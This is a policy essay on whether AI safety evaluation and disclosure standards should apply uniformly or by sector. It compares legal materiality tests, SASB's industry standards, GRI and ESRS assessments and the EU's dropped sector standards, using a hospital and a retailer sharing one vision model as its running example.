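# Uniform or sector-specific: what AI safety evaluation and reporting standards should treat as material

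## The question and the meaning of materiality

An AI safety evaluation standard sets out which risks organisations that build or use AI must test for, and how. A reporting standard sets out which facts and results they must disclose, in what form and to whom. Standard-setters have to decide whether the same requirements should apply in every sector. General-purpose models make that decision hard, because they can do many kinds of task and companies can build them into many products. One model may end up in a hospital, a bank and a software company, and different things can go wrong in each. Sustainability standard-setters faced the same problem earlier, because a mine and a bank harm the environment in different ways, and have tried several answers.

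*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same vision model used by a hospital to diagnose skin cancer and by a retailer to process returned stock. If the model is less accurate on darker skin, some of the hospital's patients will be harmed. At the retailer, fraudsters could exploit weaknesses in the model's image detection and cost the company money. Comparing accuracy across skin tones is therefore vital for the hospital's patients, but it is of no use to the retailer, which needs to test how easily a doctored photograph fools the model. That test matters much less in a clinic, where few patients have a reason to cheat.

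The hospital and the retailer are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work or products. Another organisation, the developer, trained the model. A model is the trained program that turns an input, here an image, into an output. A system is the model together with everything around it, such as the camera, the software that displays the result, any filters, and the instructions staff follow when reading the result. As Saeri and colleagues point out, both deployers control how they use the model but not how the developer trained it, so their responsibility for its risks differs from the developer's.

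### The legal test

Materiality is the test of whether information matters enough to its users' decisions that an organisation must report it. Its best-known legal form comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. TSC's board approved selling all the company's assets to National for National's shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price). The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president now chaired TSC's board.

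The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this test too loose, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Under its stricter test, an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight when deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact must be likely to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Whether an omitted fact is material therefore depends on what readers already know. The missing chairmanship was not obviously material, because the statement prominently showed National's 34% stake and its five nominees. The Court added that if the companies had left those out too, the statement would have been misleading as a matter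 of law.

Events that may never happen are harder to judge, and most AI risks are of this sort. The Court considered such an event in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988, text on FindLaw). Basic's representatives had been meeting a possible buyer since 1976, but in 1977 and 1978 the company publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. It then agreed to one, and people who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Basic's lawyers argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that test and said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will occur against its magnitude for the company as a whole. It conceded that a bright-line rule is easier to follow, but said that a rule that makes one fact always decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive".

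Basic also argued that secrecy during merger talks can benefit shareholders. The Court replied that this bears on whether a company has a duty to disclose information, not on whether the information is significant. The same distinction applies to AI. A developer may have a good reason not to publish a weakness that attackers could exploit, but the weakness is still material, and the developer might have to report it to a regulator in confidence.

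NYU Law's commentary on the case, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, notes that the formula of probability times magnitude sets no threshold for materiality: the product might have to reach $1 million, $10 million, or some other figure. It adds that juries who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The Court has nonetheless kept to case-by-case judgement. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), summarised by the law firm Proskauer, it also rejected a drug manufacturer's proposed rule that reports of side effects are material only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk.

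These rulings only partly settle the case against a fixed list of AI risks, which is also a bright line. A court looks back at one company with the evidence in front of it, while a standard-setter has to write rules in advance for thousands of organisations, many of which would like to report as little as possible.

### Financial, impact and double materiality

Accountants use a similar definition. Under guidance from the IFRS Foundation, the body behind international accounting standards, information is material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to ..." the decisions of a report's primary users. What counts as material therefore depends largely on who those users are. Financial materiality depends on whether the information could influence investors and lenders, while impact materiality depends on the effects on people, society or the environment. Under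 a double materiality rule, a company reports a matter that is material in either sense.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which large companies in the EU must follow, use double materiality, so an impact can be material even if it has no financial significance. EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, names two groups of users in its *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026): investors, lenders and other creditors; and business partners, trade unions, employers' organisations and civil society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) requires companies to use the revised standards from financial year 2027. EFRAG's draft did not require companies to report immaterial information, but the Commission's final text forbids them from doing so outside certain defined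 circumstances, which reflects the American court's worry about an avalanche of trivia.

Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), from a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, applies the same concepts to AI without changing their definitions. It suggests that companies prioritize impacts by likelihood and severity. Severity has three parts: scope (how many people an impact reaches), scale (how grave it is) and remediability (whether the people affected can return to their earlier state).

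The hospital's risk can have a material impact under those criteria without being financially material. Suppose a large hospital group uses the skin cancer model in a single clinic, and each year a few patients with darker skin get their diagnosis months late. The scope is small, but a late diagnosis can kill and nobody can undo it, so the impact is material. An investor might reasonably not care, because the clinic brings in little of the group's revenue, insurance would cover most claims, and many of the patients will never learn that the model misread their photograph. The retailer may be in the reverse position, since fraud on returned goods could reduce its profits without injuring anyone. If both companies reported only what was financially material, the retailer would disclose its risk and the hospital would not. Oddly, the same late diagnosis also becomes less material as the hospital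 group grows, because *Basic* measures magnitude against the company's activity as a whole.

A matter can also move from one category to the other. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) cite *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google*, in which an American court in May 2025 let a suit proceed over a teenager's suicide allegedly encouraged by a chatbot's messages. Harm to one person had become a legal risk for the companies. The researchers want American securities regulators to say which AI incidents are material to investors, such as systematic model failures, major outages, errors that oblige a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of access to another firm's essential model. They would rather have companies report consequences of this kind than "abstract" capabilities, because courts and investors already understand such consequences.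 But under this approach, the hospital's misread photographs would count as material only once somebody noticed and complained.

### Testing, measuring and reporting

Materiality in AI may refer to decisions about which risks to test, how to measure them, or what to report to whom. Securities law deals almost entirely with reporting. In both *TSC* and *Basic*, the managers already had the facts, and the dispute was over whether they should have disclosed them. With AI, the facts may not exist until someone runs a test, so a hospital that has never compared the model's accuracy across skin tones has no result to disclose.

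A reporting standard on its own does little to fill that gap. Companies that follow the revised ESRS assess materiality from information available to them "without undue cost or effort", and EFRAG's text says that they need not search exhaustively. It also says that the standards do not require any behaviour other than reporting. Companies will look for the difference in accuracy only if an evaluation standard, a regulator or a demanding customer requires it.

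The way a figure is measured can change a result as much as disclosure can. The shareholders in the *TSC* case stood to receive shares and warrants worth more than the shares they gave up, but the parties disagreed about how much more. At the market prices printed in the statement, the premium on TSC's common stock was 22%. The appeals court used an investment bank's lower valuation of the warrants and got 2%. The companies used the same lower valuation, but with share prices from the day they set the terms, and got 14%. The U.S. Supreme Court left it to a trial to decide whether the statement had misled anyone. AI tests allow similar choices. If one developer reports average accuracy over all images and another reports accuracy for the worst-served group, they have tested the same risk, but a reader will learn very little from comparing their figures.

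What counts as material also depends on who will use the report. A hospital choosing a model needs results by skin tone in enough detail to compare them with its own patients. An investor probably needs to know only whether the fault could lead to large liabilities. A regulator may need evidence that would be unwise to publish.

### Where the harm comes from

A simple formula helps to show which facts belong to the model and which to its use. It is an illustration only, and no court or standard-setter uses it:

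**expected harm in a deployment = rate of dangerous or faulty behaviour × exposure × reliance on the output × severity**

A deployment is a particular use of a model, with its users, safeguards, tools and stakes. The rate is the share of outputs that are wrong or dangerous. Exposure is the number of outputs in a given period, and reliance is the share of faulty outputs that people act on without catching the fault. Severity is the average harm when they do. The first three factors together give the expected number of harmful events, so the formula is *Basic*'s weighing of probability and magnitude with the probability side taken apart. With invented numbers, the two deployments might look like this:

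| | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of faulty outputs | 2% | 2% |
| Exposure (images a year) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reliance (faults acted on) | 25% | 90% |
| Harmful events a year | 50 | 18,000 |
| Severity of each | a missed or late diagnosis, or needless surgery | a wrong refund of $30 |

The retailer loses $540,000 a year, and the hospital harms 50 patients. Nobody can calculate which is worse until someone chooses a unit for severity. A financial test counts money lost by the company, and an impact test counts injury to people, so the choice of definition for materiality affects the result mainly through this last factor, severity.

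If the developer halves the fault rate, harm halves in both places. If the hospital has a second doctor check every result and reliance falls to 5%, the number of harmed patients drops from 50 to 10 and nothing changes for the retailer. The developer cannot report that improvement, because it happened in the hospital.

Even the error rate depends partly on where the model is used. Suppose the model errs on 1% of images of lighter skin and 6% of images of darker skin. Its overall error rate is 2% in a hospital where a fifth of the patients have darker skin, and 3.5% in one where half do. The factors also affect one another. Doctors may check a model less carefully once it has been right for a year, and fraudsters who discover a weakness will send more of the images that trigger it. The formula suits faults that recur often enough to count, but it gives little guidance on a rare catastrophe,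 such as a model helping someone to build a weapon, where nobody has a reliable rate and the severity hardly depends on the deployer's line of business.

### Four possible designs

Under a uniform design, every general-purpose model faces the same tests and every organisation fills in the same report. The hospital and the retailer would both report the model's accuracy by skin tone and its resistance to doctored images, even if these were irrelevant to their use of it. The appeal of this design is comparability, the degree to which a reader can infer real differences by comparing two reports.

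Sector-specific standards would give hospitals one list of material topics and retailers another. The SASB Standards do this for sustainability, with 77 industry-specific sets of topics and metrics, and were originally based on the legal definition of materiality in *TSC*. A general-purpose model does not fit such a scheme well, because its developer may sell to all the sectors at once.

A standard-setter can also leave the choice to the company, which assesses its own risks and reports those it judges material. The revised ESRS come close to this. They contain one set of topics for all industries, but each company decides which are material to it and adds its own disclosures where the standards do not cover its circumstances. The company knows its business best, but it also has the most to gain from gaming, which means improving the reported result, or escaping the duty to report it, without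 reducing the risk.

The last design is a common core of requirements that apply to everyone, with additions for particular sectors or roles. Saeri and colleagues recommend a version of it, in which companies report on a standard set of AI risks and then on risks matched to their sector's vulnerability and their role as developer, deployer or something else. A standard-setter could also combine designs, for example by fixing the measurements for everyone but letting each company judge which results to publish. If it chooses a common core, it must still decide what belongs there. The formula suggests putting the rate of faults in the core and leaving exposure, reliance and severity to the additions, but the rate can also depend on where a model is used. A developer that tests the skin cancer model mostly on lighter skin will report a rate that is wrong for many hospitals.

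## How SASB chose reporting topics for each industry

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) was an American non-profit that wrote a separate reporting standard for each industry. Its method grew out of *From Transparency to Performance*, a report that Steve Lydenberg of the investment firm Domini, Jean Rogers of the engineering consultancy Arup and David Wood of Harvard University published in June 2010. *Report Calls for Mandatory Reporting of CSR Key Performance Indicators* (2010), a press release from the Initiative for Responsible Investment, described that report as a model system for developing the indicators that companies should have to disclose. Rogers founded SASB the following year. In August 2022, the IFRS Foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes sustainability standards for investors, took over SASB's work.

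### The 2010 proposal

Only 26 companies published reports on their social responsibility in 1992, but more than 3,000 did by 2008. Lydenberg and Rogers, in *Integrated Reporting and Key Performance Indicators*, argued that readers still could not compare companies properly, because companies used different indicators, formats and time periods. Some also spent a lot of money gathering data that had little to do with their main effects on society. Lydenberg and Rogers wanted reporting to be mandatory, and added that listed American companies arguably had to report material sustainability issues already, since the securities regulator had just said this about climate change. They thought the urgent task was to agree on which issues were material in each industry.

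Their method starts with a long list of issues that could apply to any company. They suggested taking it from the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for reporting a company's impacts. The standard-setter then picks an industry classification and scores every issue in every subsector on five factors: financial effects, present or likely regulation, whether companies in the subsector already report on the issue, how much stakeholders care about it, and how much room it leaves for innovation. Their example classification had 114 subsectors, with gold mining separate from coal mining.

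Fuel efficiency scores well for airlines on all five. Fuel is a large cost, governments may soon regulate its use, many airlines already publish figures, environmentalists worry about it, and somebody could invent an alternative to jet fuel. Once it has scored all the issues, the standard-setter ranks them and keeps the most important. Lydenberg and Rogers expected an airline's list to include fuel efficiency, climate change, safety, effects on communities, customer satisfaction and labour relations. Finally, the standard-setter gives each issue a measure, such as passenger miles flown per gallon, crashes per mile flown over the past decade, or the noise of the engines. Lydenberg and Rogers thought each subsector would have 10 to 20 indicators, some shared with other subsectors.

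The article gives no weights for the five factors and no threshold for including an issue, so two careful standard-setters could produce different lists. Its method also favors issues that an industry already reports on. If no hospital publishes the accuracy of its diagnostic models by skin tone, that lack of reporting counts against including the issue, even though it may be part of the problem.

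Lydenberg and Rogers left open who should choose and update the indicators, but named accounting bodies, financial regulators and stock exchanges as candidates. The IFRS Foundation, an accounting body, eventually took on this work.

### Evidence of money and evidence of interest

SASB kept the outline of this procedure but used a narrower test. According to IR Impact's *Developing the SASB framework*, SASB could include a topic in an industry's standard only if there was evidence of both financial impact and investor interest. In the 2010 version, strong public concern might have made up for a modest effect on profits. SASB's test ruled that out, so the method changed from a mix of financial and impact materiality to financial materiality alone.

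The late diagnoses at the hospital group's single clinic would probably fail both halves of this test until a lawsuit succeeded. A test like this is probably good at finding issues that have already hurt companies in an industry. It is likely to be slow to find the faults of a new technology, which have not yet had time to become expensive or well known.

SASB also asked companies, investors and others to comment on its drafts. It wanted its standards to be "evidence based" and "market informed", in the words of its *Conceptual Framework* project page, which covers the principles behind the standards. Comments on a 2020 draft of those principles showed its staff that many people were still confused about what SASB meant by materiality.

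Outsiders also have trouble checking how SASB applied the test. The ISSB staff paper *Stakeholder feedback and project next steps* (2026) reports that some respondents wanted a published summary of the original reasons for including each topic and metric. Without those reasons, a reader cannot tell whether SASB left out a topic because the evidence was weak or because nobody had looked for evidence.

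### From 26 categories to a topic

SASB built its own industry classification, the Sustainable Industry Classification System, which has 77 industries in 11 sectors. It groups companies by the sustainability risks and opportunities they share, whereas ordinary classifications group them mainly by what they sell. SASB also drew up 26 general issue categories under five headings: environment, social capital, human capital, business model and innovation, and leadership and governance. A disclosure topic is the version of one of these categories that SASB wrote for a particular industry.

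The IFRS Foundation's *Materiality Finder*, an online tool for comparing industries, shows how three categories turn into topics for hospitals and for soft drinks companies:

| General issue category | Health care delivery | Non-alcoholic beverages |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality and safety | Quality of care and patient satisfaction | (no topic) |
| Customer welfare | Management of controlled substances | Health and nutrition |
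| Selling practices and product labelling | Pricing and billing transparency | Product labelling and marketing |

Product quality and safety covers "unintended characteristics" of goods or services that could endanger the people who use them. For a hospital, this means quality of care. The soft drinks standard has no topic in that row, although a bottler can sell a contaminated batch. A soft drink's best-known health risk is its sugar, which the manufacturer adds on purpose. SASB puts harmful qualities that are part of a product's design in a separate category, customer welfare, and the soft drinks standard covers health and nutrition there. An empty cell therefore means only that the industry's standard has no topic in that category. SASB may have covered the risk in another row or thought it too small to include.

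The IFRS Foundation counted 444 topics and 981 metrics in the 77 standards in 2022. That is five or six topics for each industry, with one to three metrics for each topic. SASB's 26 categories and 77 industries make 2,002 possible combinations, and it left nearly four-fifths of them empty. This gives companies a short list to report on and readers less irrelevant information, but the list is only useful if SASB chose the right topics. Researchers have separately tested whether those topics predict a company's performance.

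Some issues came up in almost every industry. SASB included climate-related content for 68 of the 77, for example. Even a scheme that starts from the differences between industries can end up with something close to a common core, which raises the question of whether each industry needs its own version of it.

Each standard has four parts: an industry description, disclosure topics, metrics and technical protocols. The description helps companies work out whether they belong to the industry. Metrics can be figures or written explanations. The protocols define terms and specify what to count, so whether two companies' figures are comparable can depend on them.

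The UK Sustainability Disclosure Technical Advisory Committee's *Letter to ISSB Chair* (2026), from the experts who advise the British government on adopting ISSB standards, points out that a draft standard for agricultural products does not define "direct farming". The draft has one set of metrics for direct farming and another for crops bought from other growers. The committee imagines a company that supplies smallholders with materials and advice, chooses the crop, sets the planting schedule and buys the whole harvest, but neither employs the farmers nor owns the land. The draft does not make clear whether this company should report on land use and working conditions as a farmer or on its suppliers as a buyer. This classification also determines whether emissions from the fields count as the company's own.

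Many companies in AI are in that position. A software firm might adapt another developer's model to read skin photographs, write the instructions for clinicians and sell the result to hospitals. A standard with separate sets of metrics for developers and deployers would need a definition that settles which set the firm must use.

### What the technology standards leave out

None of the 26 category definitions mentions AI, though several are broad enough to cover it. A model that misreads photographs of darker skin has an unintended characteristic that endangers patients, so it belongs under product quality and safety. A chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking might belong under customer welfare. Critical incident risk management covers unlikely accidents with severe consequences for society, so it could include a model that helps someone build a weapon. The retailer's problem with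 customers' doctored photographs is harder to place, because SASB lists fraud under business ethics, which concerns the company's conduct rather than its customers'.

A category affects a company only if the standard for that company's industry has a topic under it. The standard for software and IT services has six topics: the environmental footprint of hardware, data privacy and freedom of expression, data security, the recruitment and management of skilled staff, intellectual property and competition, and systemic risks from disruptions to technology. Its metrics include energy and water use, the number of data breaches, losses from privacy lawsuits, and how long customers went without service. The standard for internet media and services covers many of the same topics, but it adds advertising to the privacy topic and has no topic on systemic risk.

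Some of these metrics measure side effects of AI, such as the electricity and water that data centres use. But a company could report every figure in either standard without revealing how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, which tests it ran before release, or whether the model works worse for some groups of people. The gap is not surprising, because SASB finished its full set of standards in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, but it shows how quickly a list of material topics can fall behind a changing product.

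The hospital standard's topic on quality of care is broad enough to include a faulty diagnostic model, but a general measure of quality would mix the model's mistakes with every other cause of poor treatment. A reader could see that care had worsened without knowing that software was responsible.

### "Refer to and consider"

The SASB Standards get most of their current authority from IFRS S1, the ISSB's general standard on sustainability reporting. Companies that follow IFRS S1 must disclose the sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect their prospects. To identify these, a company "shall refer to and consider the applicability of" the SASB topics, since IFRS S1 has no list of its own. The company might conclude that the topics do not apply.

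The IFRS Foundation's *Using ISSB Industry-based Guidance when applying ISSB Standards* (2025) explains that "shall" means "must", so a company cannot ignore the SASB Standards and still say that it complies with IFRS S1. The company must consider them but does not have to apply them.

A hospital group would first identify the industry or industries its business most resembles. It would then read the disclosure topics for health care delivery and could drop any that don't help identify a risk to its prospects. For the topics it keeps, it would review the metrics and could replace one if other hospitals in its region use a different measure that gives investors more information. Finally, it would decide whether the resulting information is material, and could drop a topic if it isn't.

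A company that drops a SASB topic must still give investors useful information about the risks to its prospects, including metrics that suit its industry. Likewise, even without an AI topic, IFRS S1 requires a developer to disclose the risk if a fault in its model could seriously damage the business. But developers have no shared measure, so one might publish an error rate, another the number of complaints, and a third a paragraph about its commitment to safety.

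The IFRS Foundation expects the SASB Standards to make companies' reports more comparable and to save companies money, because they do not have to start from scratch. Both effects seem plausible, but they depend on companies choosing to use the same metrics.

ISSB staff reported in February 2026 that some standard-setters and accounting firms were still unsure how much authority the SASB Standards have, even though the explanation had been public since July 2025. Deloitte, one of the firms, wanted the ISSB to state in the standards that IFRS S1's materiality rules also apply to them. Other respondents objected to the name "Standards" and to the word "shall" in the technical protocols, because both make voluntary guidance look compulsory. The British committee suggested the name "ISSB Guidance on the Industry-based Sustainability Disclosures". The relationship between the two sets of standards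 was still under discussion in the autumn. ISCA's *SR News*, a bulletin from Singapore's institute of accountants, lists it among the subjects of the ISSB's October 2026 meeting.

An AI standard-setter might like the phrase "refer to and consider" because it lets a hospital reject a test that does not suit it. The ISSB's experience suggests the standard-setter would have to spell out in the rule what a company must show before rejecting one.

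### The cost of upkeep

In July 2024 the ISSB decided to revise the SASB Standards in stages, starting with 12 industries. Its first draft, in July 2025, proposed full revisions of nine standards, eight for mining, oil and related industries and one for processed foods. It also proposed smaller changes to 41 other standards to make their treatment of greenhouse gas emissions, energy, water, workers' health and safety, and labour practices more consistent. A second draft, in March 2026, proposed full revisions for the remaining three of the 12 industries, covering agricultural products; meat, poultry and dairy; and electric utilities.

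The changes to the 41 standards are directly relevant to the choice between uniform and tailored rules. When a standard-setter writes the same topic separately for dozens of industries, the versions become inconsistent and somebody later has to reconcile them. To address the cause, the British committee recommended dividing the material into general disclosures, topic disclosures that are the same for every industry, and disclosures that are truly specific to one industry.

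The consultation on the July 2025 draft lasted 150 days. ISSB staff held 183 meetings with more than 380 organisations and received 238 letters and survey responses. Most respondents supported the work, but some struggled with the draft's length and complexity. New Zealand's External Reporting Board wrote that it had been "unable to engage stakeholders effectively" because it had too little time and the subject was too technical. To comment usefully on a coal mining metric, for example, a person has to understand coal mining, the subject of the metric and the ISSB's rules, and few people know all three. ISSB staff also acknowledged "consultation fatigue", since other standard-setters were asking the same people for their views. According to the IFRS Foundation's project page, the ISSB was still discussing responses on the nine full revisions in May 2026.

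Detailed feedback was especially hard to get from investors. ISSB staff found that almost all the investors who responded to the 2025 draft supported the project. But when the UK Sustainability Disclosure Technical Advisory Committee asked investors and other users about the March 2026 draft, only one took part, and that one gave no detailed comments on the three standards. Investors may like the idea of industry-specific reporting but not have time to study how a meat company should measure its effect on land. The lack of detailed feedback is awkward because investor interest is half of the evidence used in SASB's method. The committee concluded that it was difficult to say how useful the metrics are to investors.

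The committee urged the ISSB to pause its industry-by-industry review. It argued that too many detailed disclosures could distract companies from the general standards and take resources away from managing the risks themselves. It saw a case for letting companies develop their own industry-specific reporting first, and standardising it once their practices had begun to converge. That may work for an issue where companies have similar reasons to be open. In AI, however, the companies best placed to establish reporting practices are the developers whose models would be assessed, and the measures they chose would be hard to replace once they became customary.

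### The choice of July 2026

In *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), ISSB staff compared three plans for what to revise next. The board could fully revise the six standards in the technology and communications sector. It could revise how the standards treat one or more matters, such as AI or forced labour, in every industry where that would help investors. Or it could review the descriptions and disclosure topics of all 77 industries, but not the metrics.

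The staff agreed that addressing AI across all industries at once would make the standards more consistent and could fill gaps that matter to investors. Their main objection was the amount of informed comment it would require. The board would need people who understand AI in hospitals, banks and dozens of other industries at the same time, and the July 2025 draft had shown how difficult that is. With too few such people, the new metrics would rest on weak evidence. The staff also doubted that the board could judge a topic properly before it had checked the industry's description and boundaries. Skipping that step might produce disclosures that were "not well-calibrated to each industry". A narrower matter would be easier to consult on but less useful to investors. Some people might also think the ISSB was losing confidence in industry-specific reporting.

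Reviewing every pairing of industry and topic would have answered a long-standing complaint that the classification does not fit some countries, including emerging economies. It would also have shown which business activities the standards miss. But there are more than 400 pairings, and the board would have had to consult all 77 industries, although the staff expected this to be simpler than discussing detailed metrics. Investors would have gained little at first, because the review would not have produced the comparable figures they want. Some standards would have had new metrics from the earlier revisions, while others kept their old ones. If the board found that an industry was missing, it could not have written metrics for it in the same phase.

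The staff recommended revising the standards for the technology sector. Investors had repeatedly asked for better disclosure from the sector, which made up 38% of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large global companies, by market value at the end of April 2026. Technology companies face new rules on data, use large amounts of energy and water, and are putting AI into their products and operations. Revising the sector's six related standards would also take less time and need fewer experts. Together with the revisions already under way for 12 other industries, this work would fully revise about 40% of all the metrics in the SASB Standards.

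This plan has drawbacks too. It could lead companies to expect the ISSB to work through the other sectors one by one, which the board has not promised. Twenty companies also account for 74% of the sector's value in the index, and 16 of them are in the United States. The staff's answer was to explain the choice clearly and seek comments from around the world. That may not stop a few very large companies from strongly influencing the metrics, since they also know the most about the technology.

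According to the ISSB (2026), all 12 members of the board chose the technology sector on 22 July 2026, and staff were to begin preparing a draft. The British committee asked for a pause in a letter dated the same day.

The decision is weak evidence that AI reporting belongs in a technology standard. The staff based their case mainly on workload, timing and investor demand, and did not claim AI matters only to technology companies. They suggested what the board learns about AI could inform later updates to other industries. They expected to finish a substantial part of the work before the ISSB's next work plan, which the board intended to start in 2028. Health care and retail are outside the technology sector, so the developer of the skin cancer model may have AI topics to report on years before the hospital and the retailer that use it.

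## What happens when companies decide what is material

A standard-setter can tell companies how to assess materiality and let each one draw up its own list of topics, which avoids writing and updating a list for every industry. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) and EFRAG, which drafts the ESRS, took this approach, though GRI also publishes lists for some sectors. The approach suits AI in one respect, since no standard-setter could list in advance every use a hospital might find for a model.

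### A GRI assessment

Under the GRI Standards, a company's material topics are those that represent its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people. *GRI 3: Material Topics* (GRI, 2021) describes four steps for finding them. The steps are guidance, so a company may identify its topics another way, but it must explain how.

The hospital group that uses the skin cancer model in one clinic would start with an overview of its activities, its business partners and the people its work affects. The overview should include people who have no direct relationship with the group or cannot speak for themselves. GRI (2021) adds in *GRI 1: Foundation* that some people may not know they have a stake in the company. A patient who never learns that software analysed their photograph is one such person.

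Next, the hospital group looks for harms and benefits that have occurred or could occur. It can draw on complaints, safety inspections, legal reviews, news reports and outside experts. It must also include harms that it does not cause by itself. GRI gives the example of a manufacturer whose products contain cobalt mined by children. The manufacturer is linked to the child labour through its supply chain, even if it did nothing to cause it. Likewise, the hospital group cannot ignore late diagnoses just because another company trained the model.

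The group then assesses how significant each impact is. For harm that has already happened, significance depends on severity, which GRI divides into scale, scope and remediability, as Partnership on AI does. For possible harm, likelihood counts too, but severity takes precedence if human rights are at stake. GRI's example is the operator of a nuclear power plant, which may give priority to deaths in a natural disaster even though other incidents are more likely. *Basic* weighs probability against magnitude without such a rule. A developer that followed GRI could hardly give the lowest priority to the risk of its model helping to build a weapon just because it is improbable.

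GRI also forbids companies from offsetting harms with benefits. If the model finds most patients' cancers sooner, the group can report that, but the late diagnoses still count in full.

Finally, the group sorts its impacts into topics, ranks them and reports on those above a threshold, which GRI lets it choose. It cannot leave out a topic because the topic is difficult to report on, because the group has not yet begun to manage the problem, or because the problem has no financial effect. The group's board should approve the list, and GRI recommends that an outside party check the process.

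Under GRI's guidance, a company ranks each impact against its own other impacts. GRI has a good reason for this, because a company that compared its greenhouse gas emissions with the whole world's would always conclude that they were insignificant. But the resulting lists are hard to compare across companies. Suppose a large hospital group ranks infections, medication errors and a dozen other problems above its skin cancer model, and reports only its top ten topics. A small chain of skin clinics that uses the same model might rank it first. Only the small chain would then report on the model, even though both companies followed the guidance.

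### Giving a reason for leaving a topic out

GRI partly makes up for this freedom with its Sector Standards, which list "likely material" topics for a sector. A company must review every topic on the list for its sector. If it decides that a topic is not material, it must name the topic and explain why in its content index, a table that shows where each disclosure appears.

The list for oil and gas includes land and resource rights, because drilling projects can force people from their homes. A company could leave the topic out by stating that all its projects are in uninhabited areas and that it has no plans to start any elsewhere. GRI says a brief explanation like this is enough.

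This is more definite than the ISSB's "refer to and consider", and it would be easy to copy for AI. A list for hospitals might include differences in accuracy between groups of patients. A hospital that uses AI only to schedule appointments could dismiss the topic in a sentence. A hospital that diagnoses skin cancer with AI would have to report on it or publish a reason for not doing so, which doctors, patients and journalists could challenge. It could not honestly call the topic immaterial on the grounds that nobody has measured the difference. It could say that other problems are more serious, but a reader would find that very hard to check.

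The duty is also limited to sectors for which GRI has published a standard. A company that does not meet all of GRI's requirements can instead claim to report "with reference to" the GRI Standards, a weaker claim that does not oblige it to explain missing topics.

GRI is less strict about sector-specific metrics than about sector-specific topics. Each Sector Standard matches topics with disclosures from GRI's Topic Standards, which any industry can use. A company that omits one of those disclosures must give one of four reasons: the disclosure does not apply, the law forbids it, the information is confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. If the company lacks the information, it must also say what it is doing to obtain it and how long that should take. But GRI only recommends the metrics it has added for a single sector, and a company can skip them without giving a reason.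 If GRI added accuracy by skin tone as a metric just for hospitals, a hospital could accept the topic as material and still leave out the figure.

Some AI standards already have a similar rule for safeguards. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to Saeri and colleagues, it requires a statement that lists every control (a measure for reducing risk) in the standard and justifies including or excluding each one.

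### An ESRS assessment

An ESRS assessment starts in much the same way, with the company's business, its suppliers and its customers. The company considers ten general topics, from climate change to business conduct. None is about AI, so the hospital group would probably consider its skin cancer model under the topic of consumers and end-users.

The company then judges its impacts by severity and likelihood, as under GRI, and the effects on its own finances by likelihood and size. Because the ESRS use double materiality, the hospital's late diagnoses and the retailer's losses could each be material.

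As written, this covers both deployments better than SASB's purely financial test, but it does not require the hospital to compare the model's results by skin tone.

The hospital may also have trouble getting the information from its supplier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) lets companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse to give reporting companies more information than a voluntary standard for smaller companies specifies. A small developer could probably refuse to provide accuracy figures by skin tone for the hospital's sustainability report. However, the limit covers only requests made for that report, so the hospital could still demand the figures to manage its own risks, for example as a condition of buying the model.

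Auditors check the company's judgement, but the directive also reduces how much checking they will have to do. The Commission was due to adopt standards for "limited" assurance by October 2026, but now has until July 2027. With limited assurance, an auditor does less testing than in a normal audit and reports only whether anything suggests the information is wrong. The EU had planned to consider "reasonable" assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, but dropped the idea to save companies money.

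### The EU's abandoned sector standards

The EU had planned to supplement these company assessments with sector-specific standards, and the Commission had until 30 June 2026 to adopt the first set. The directive, dated 24 February 2026, removed the Commission's power to adopt them.

The directive's preamble gives one specific reason, which is to avoid increasing the number of datapoints companies must report. This was part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive. The preamble cites a report on European competitiveness that called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The directive also limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover.

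In place of the standards, the Commission may publish guidance for particular sectors, including help identifying what is likely to be material for a typical company. This seems similar to GRI's lists, but a company could ignore the guidance without explaining why. Whether the Commission publishes any depends on "demand" from the companies that have to report. The Commission should consult other interested parties about the content, but the preamble does not mention demand from investors, patients or anyone else who reads the reports.

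The official reason is sound only if sector standards are added to the general requirements. The EU's would have been, because companies would still have had to assess all the general topics. SASB used its industry lists to shorten the work. A similar European list might have spared thousands of companies from working out separately what usually matters in their industry. Without one, two hospital groups can choose different topics and measures, and a reader cannot easily tell whether they face different risks or just disagree about what is worth reporting.

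The EU also didn't find out whether mandatory sector standards work, because it repealed the Commission's power to adopt them before the Commission had adopted any. The repeal mostly shows that such standards are politically vulnerable when companies already complain about the length of the general ones. The ISSB faced similar complaints about complexity, but it kept its industry standards and decided to revise more of them.

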